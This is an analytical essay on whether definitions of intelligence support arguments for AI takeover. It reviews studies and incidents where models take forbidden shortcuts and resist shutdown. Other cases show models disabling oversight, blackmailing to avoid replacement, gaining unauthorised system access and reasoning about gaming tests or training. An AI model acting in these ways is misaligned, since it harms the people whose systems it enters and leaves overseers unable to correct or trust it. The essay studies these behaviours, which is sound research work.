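Greater intelligence can make people more powerful even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Suppose power is the sum of five independent, equally important traits, one of them intelligence, and each follows a bell curve. In a population of a million, the most powerful person would typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and around 15,000 people would be more intelligent. Yet raising anyone's intelligence, with the other traits unchanged, would still make that person more powerful. Developers might also be able to raise an AI's intelligence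 far beyond the human range, where comparisons between people tell us little.

Klein accepted the picture of competing groups but thought it shouldn't reassure anyone, because AI systems can communicate with one another more easily than with people. Klein added that a single AI is "already a collective" because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share its learned parameters. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, made a similar point. Human groups have to combine people with different abilities, since a great physicist may understand little about society and a president may not know what physics makes possible. One AI might have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals.

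These replies weaken Patel's contrast between one AI that outthinks everyone and many that outcompete everyone, because many cooperating copies could do both. But copies don't automatically share a goal. Two copies of a program built to win its own games of Go are opponents when they play each other. Copies would cooperate on a takeover only if their goals concerned the state of the world instead of each copy's own success, or if they found a bargain that suited them all. They would also need somebody to provide the computers they run on.

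An automated firm could also be an agent even if none of its parts is one. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with several systems. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems pursue higher earnings, though none of them has that goal individually. Carlsmith's argument could therefore apply to Patel's picture, with the firm as the planner. People might also lose influence in Patel's world because firms without human workers were cheaper to run, even if no AI sought power. That outcome wouldn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

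### Where the burden of proof goes

A definition of intelligence that makes one step of an argument easier to defend can make another step harder. Suppose that, of 100 AI systems developers might build, 90 predict well, 60 of those 90 can also achieve goals in many environments, and 20 of those 60 would seek power. The table applies three definitions of "intelligent" to these 100 systems.

| An intelligent system is one that | Systems that count as intelligent | Share of those that seek power |
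|---|---|---|
| predicts well | 90 | 22% |
| achieves goals in many environments | 60 | 33% |
| works to keep its options open | 20 | 100% |

Under every definition, 20 of the 100 systems seek power. The last definition makes "intelligent systems seek power" true by stipulation. It makes "superintelligence is dangerous" only nearly so, because an agent that keeps its options open may take nothing from anyone. But anyone who uses this definition has to show that developers are building systems that are intelligent in that sense. Showing that a system writes good software or proves theorems isn't enough, because a system could do both and still let people switch it off.

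Under the first definition, it is easy to show that language models are intelligent, since developers train them to predict text and can measure how well they do it. But most intelligent systems in the example don't seek power, so someone who fears a takeover must explain what would make a predictor seek power.

It is a mistake to use a different definition of intelligence in each step of the argument. Someone might observe that 90% of the systems are intelligent because they predict well, and add that all intelligent systems seek power because intelligence means keeping options open. They would then conclude that 90% of the systems seek power, when the true figure is 20%. Müller and Cannon suspected this kind of error in the standard argument.

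People who think AI is safe can make the same mistake in reverse. They might argue that intelligence is only prediction, that predictors want nothing, and that more intelligent AI will therefore want nothing. But the 20 power-seeking systems in the example also count as intelligent under that definition, because they all predict well. The Scientist AI proposal avoids this mistake because Bengio and his colleagues argue separately that their training method wouldn't give the predictor goals.

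### Threat models and definitions compared

The next table applies the three families of definition to the four threat models. Each cell first gives what follows if a system is intelligent in that sense, then what we still need to show.

| Threat model | Option preservation | Reward | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a goal-directed agent | *Settled:* it favours having more options. *Open:* whether anyone builds such a system, whether its gains come at people's expense and whether it could win. | *Settled:* it is good at pursuing rewarded goals. *Open:* what goals it has, whether power serves them well enough and whether it could win. | *Settled:* it forecasts well. *Open:* whether it has goals or ways to act, and all the later steps. |
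| Tampering with reward | *Settled:* nothing, since the definition involves no reward. *Open:* whether the system has a reward signal, values it and can change it. | *Settled:* it is good at earning reward. *Open:* whether it values the signal itself and can change it. | *Settled:* nothing about reward. *Open:* whether its training gives it credit for making its data easier to predict. |
| Expansion for the sake of options | *Settled:* it favours more options, whatever they are for. *Open:* whether anyone builds such a system and whether its expansion harms people. | *Settled:* nothing about wanting options for their own sake. *Open:* whether designers or training made options a goal. | *Settled:* nothing about wanting options. *Open:* whether someone gave the system that aim. |
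| Harm through a predictor | *Settled:* nothing, since a system that only predicts need not count as intelligent. *Open:* how good its forecasts are and what people do with them. | *Settled:* it forecasts well where doing so earns reward. *Open:* how well it forecasts elsewhere and what people do with the results. | *Settled:* its forecasts are good. *Open:* how people react to them and whether someone builds an agent around the system. |

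The option-preservation column treats the definition as a description of a system's goal, as Wissner-Gross does. Empowerment used only as a score would support fewer conclusions, because it doesn't measure what a system's goal is.

The threat model in which a system expands to gain more options depends most on a definition. Its central premise, that the system seeks options, is already part of Wissner-Gross's account of intelligence. Under the other accounts, someone has to show that a designer or a training process gave the system that aim. The takeover model depends less on any definition. Even if a system seeks power by its nature, we still have to ask whether anyone will build it, whether it would come into conflict with people, and whether it would win.

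One way to test whether an argument for AI catastrophe rests on a definition of intelligence is to replace the word "intelligent" with the abilities and aims that the argument requires. Carlsmith invites readers who dislike the word to substitute a list of abilities, and his six premises can all be stated that way. The claim that an intelligent machine must resist confinement does depend on the word. Without it, the claim is that a machine with certain abilities will also want to keep its options open, which requires evidence about the machine.

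## Does the behaviour of current AI systems fit any of these definitions?

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages, first to predict text and then by reinforcement, which gives it higher scores for better answers or completed tasks. The first stage improves what prediction definitions measure, and the second what reward definitions measure. Many of these models now work as agents with access to files, tools and websites, so we can compare their behaviour with what each family of definitions would lead us to expect.

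Someone who thinks intelligence comes from keeping future options open should expect capable models to gather resources and avoid shutdown even when no task requires it. Someone who equates intelligence with earning reward should expect this mainly when it helps with the kind of task developers scored, and more often after reinforcement learning. Someone who equates intelligence with prediction should expect a model to imitate the people and characters in its training text, including their wish to survive, so its behaviour should change with the role and story in the prompt. These expectations don't follow strictly from the definitions, which don't specify what training produces.

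Suppose we told a model to reach one particular state in room B of the three-door example. An agent that sought options would still choose door C, while an agent that aimed to do the task well would choose door B. An imitator would do what its character would do, so an imitator of a conscientious employee would also choose door B. It would then be hard to distinguish from the agent that aimed to do the task well.

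### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a similar test. The researchers gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit work through someone else's higher-priority account. To detect shortcuts, the researchers relied mainly on software that checked the state of the files and services, not on the models' explanations.

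Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Each condition in the table covers 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful (baseline) | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with the job described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with the job described as critical and in existential terms | 3 |
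| Useful, with a vague rule about it | 14 |
| Useful and permitted | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, with the official procedure blocked | 37 |

The models took the shortcut only once when it was permitted but useless for the job. An agent that valued options for their own sake would have had little reason to pass it up. This is evidence against the expectation that agents preserve their options, though some of the useless shortcuts may not have given the agent any extra control.

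The models broke the rules most often when they couldn't finish the job any other way. In one such case, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, so it took them from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

Describing the job as critical made no difference. This is slight evidence against imitation, since characters in stories tend to take bigger risks when more is at stake. But the models did respond to other changes in wording. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

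Those two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the main test, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. If seeking options were part of intelligence, we wouldn't expect such a large difference between leading models. The difference more likely reflects how each company trains its models.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the transcripts and judged that 83 of the 86 shortcuts served the assigned job. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first. The models might have behaved better than usual because they recognised that they were being tested. The researchers found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 transcripts, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

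### Control and success

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much control agents have over what happens to them. Standard empowerment depends on what an agent could do, but they estimated how much information its actual actions carry about later situations, so two agents with the same tools can get different scores. They trained a program to recognise what an agent would observe later, and calculated how much knowing the agent's action helped the program.

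They tested four models on copies of four real websites. On three of the sites, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. When they pooled all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

Some of the measured control was useless. On the copy of Reddit, the Qwen model left for outside websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it do the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages, which counted as influence in the estimate.

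The team also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site. In 137 of 182 runs, GPT-4o found the username and password on a hidden page and logged in. Its estimated empowerment rose when it entered these credentials, so the measure could help people notice when an agent gains access to something important. But the agent had to log in to do its task, so this doesn't show that it wanted access for its own sake. The correlation with reward doesn't show this either.

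### Before and after reinforcement learning

The reward expectation also concerns how training changes behaviour. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios give a model a chance to evade shutdown, deceive people or hide unwanted behaviour. A second model judges whether each answer shows such a goal.

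*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied this test to OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from many points in training. The reinforcement learning stage uses tasks such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the answer.

| Stage of training (smaller model) | Answers that showed an instrumental goal |
|---|---|
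| After training on example answers | 25% |
| After training on people's or models' preferences between answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 36% before these last two stages to 22% in the final version. The fall is more convincing than the rise before it. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the versions on either side of the peak at step 200 had rates of 34% and 38%. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers.

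These results count against the simple idea that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. They fit more easily with a narrower version of the reward expectation, because a model gains little from money or survival when it is solving a mathematics problem. Alparslan and colleagues also note that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing whatever produces it. They limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have hidden some instrumental goals if later versions reasoned for longer before answering.

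### Shutdown and the wording of instructions

The best-known experiments on self-preservation are from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a shutdown would come partway through. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt didn't tell it to allow the shutdown, and in seven when it did. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

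An agent with a strong drive to survive wouldn't usually abandon that drive because of one sentence. The large drop suggests that o3 was often trying to follow an instruction to finish the problems, which conflicted with the shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares such cases to telling a model to recommend one dessert, then telling it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite a follow-up analysis in which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attribute much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions.

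This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Palisade later told the models more clearly that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance generally fell, but Chin reports that Grok 4 still resisted about 90% of the time. Perhaps the model gave too much weight to finishing the task, or perhaps the prompt still suggested a story in which machines resist.

Other tests also show that the prompt has a large effect. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, found that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable oversight in about 5% of runs when the prompt strongly emphasised a goal, and in below 1% without that emphasis. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2025) also found that goals in the developer's instructions significantly influenced how often GPT-5 behaved deceptively. Either imitation or the pursuit of assigned goals could explain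 these results.

A result from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fits imitation somewhat better. In a fictional scenario, a model that was about to be replaced could blackmail the person responsible. After Anthropic trained Claude on explicit safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. If the stories helped cause this drop, other stories may have helped cause the blackmail. But the training combined stories with principles, so we can't tell how much the stories contributed.

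### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers treated this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

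Summerfield and his co-authors say that the AI research often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human beliefs and desires. One widely repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived the person by posing as blind. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.

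They also compare models to actors. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't tell us whether an actor would commit crimes outside the theatre. This is a good reason to be cautious about InstrumentalEval. One of its scenarios prompts the model to describe its plans for managing critics at a climate conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that answers with a secret plan may just be playing the role the scenario seems to set up.

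*Instrumental Choices* avoids several of these problems. It uses ordinary jobs, varies one condition at a time and counts every run, so the finding that usefulness matters doesn't depend on a striking anecdote. It also doesn't require a claim about what models want.

The comparison with actors is less reassuring once a model can use tools. A language model that plays a hacker while connected to the internet can do real damage whether or not it has desires of its own.

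### When the targets were real

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were instructed in their prompts to find a secret on a fictional target and were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Of the incidents in the paper, this one concerned Anthropic most. The model needed an email address to open an account on the repository and thought it needed a phone number to get that address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Nobody had given it the goal of acquiring money. This is close to instrumental convergence, but the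 search for money was a small step in an assigned task.

Anthropic's two main criticisms are that the models pursued the exercises recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever justified carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. In some cases, the models tried to stop the exercise.

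All this is more consistent with an agent too determined to finish its task than with one collecting access for later use. But the models had instructions to attack something in these exercises, so the results reveal little about what they would do without such instructions. Anthropic is also judging its own products, although it has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. In its first report, the company accepted the models' written statements about their beliefs, and it now says it shouldn't have based such strong claims on them.

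It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on. More alignment training reduced them. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

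### Reasoning about training

Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports reasoning that resembles this. In standard tests at Apollo Research, in scenarios that didn't mention training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train future models on its actions, so a bad action now could make similar ones more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do.

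The model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to work out what would earn reward.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers describe related reasoning in the company's own models. By the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, these models produced elaborate reasoning about whether they were in a test and what it rewarded. A model might correctly recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience.

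This bears on the dispute about whether trained systems pursue reward, as AIXI does, or only have habits that reward has shaped. Some current models evidently can reason about the scoring process, which a system would need to do to tamper with its reward deliberately. But a system can think about a score without valuing it. Training text also contains many discussions of machines that protect their goals, so imitation may account for some of what GLM-5.3 wrote.

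### Separating reward from imitation

The evidence fits the reward expectation best and the option-preservation expectation worst, provided the reward expectation is only that models sometimes seek resources or resist control when doing so helps with a task. But it fits the reward expectation only slightly better than the imitation expectation. A model that imitated a determined employee would also take shortcuts mostly when they were useful, and OLMo-3 gave fewer instrumental answers after reinforcement learning than before it.

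*Instrumental Choices* has good control conditions but compares only finished models, while the OLMo-3 study follows training but relies on written scenarios. A better test would run the workplace jobs on one model at many points in its training. If reinforcement learning teaches models to put the task first, the model should break the rules more often as training continues when the official procedure is blocked, but still ignore useless shortcuts. If imitation matters more, changing the character in the prompt from a cautious clerk to a ruthless manager should have a bigger effect than further training. If the model takes useless shortcuts more often as training continues, that would suggest it has come to value options for their own sake.

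Researchers would then need to find out which part of the training caused any change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.
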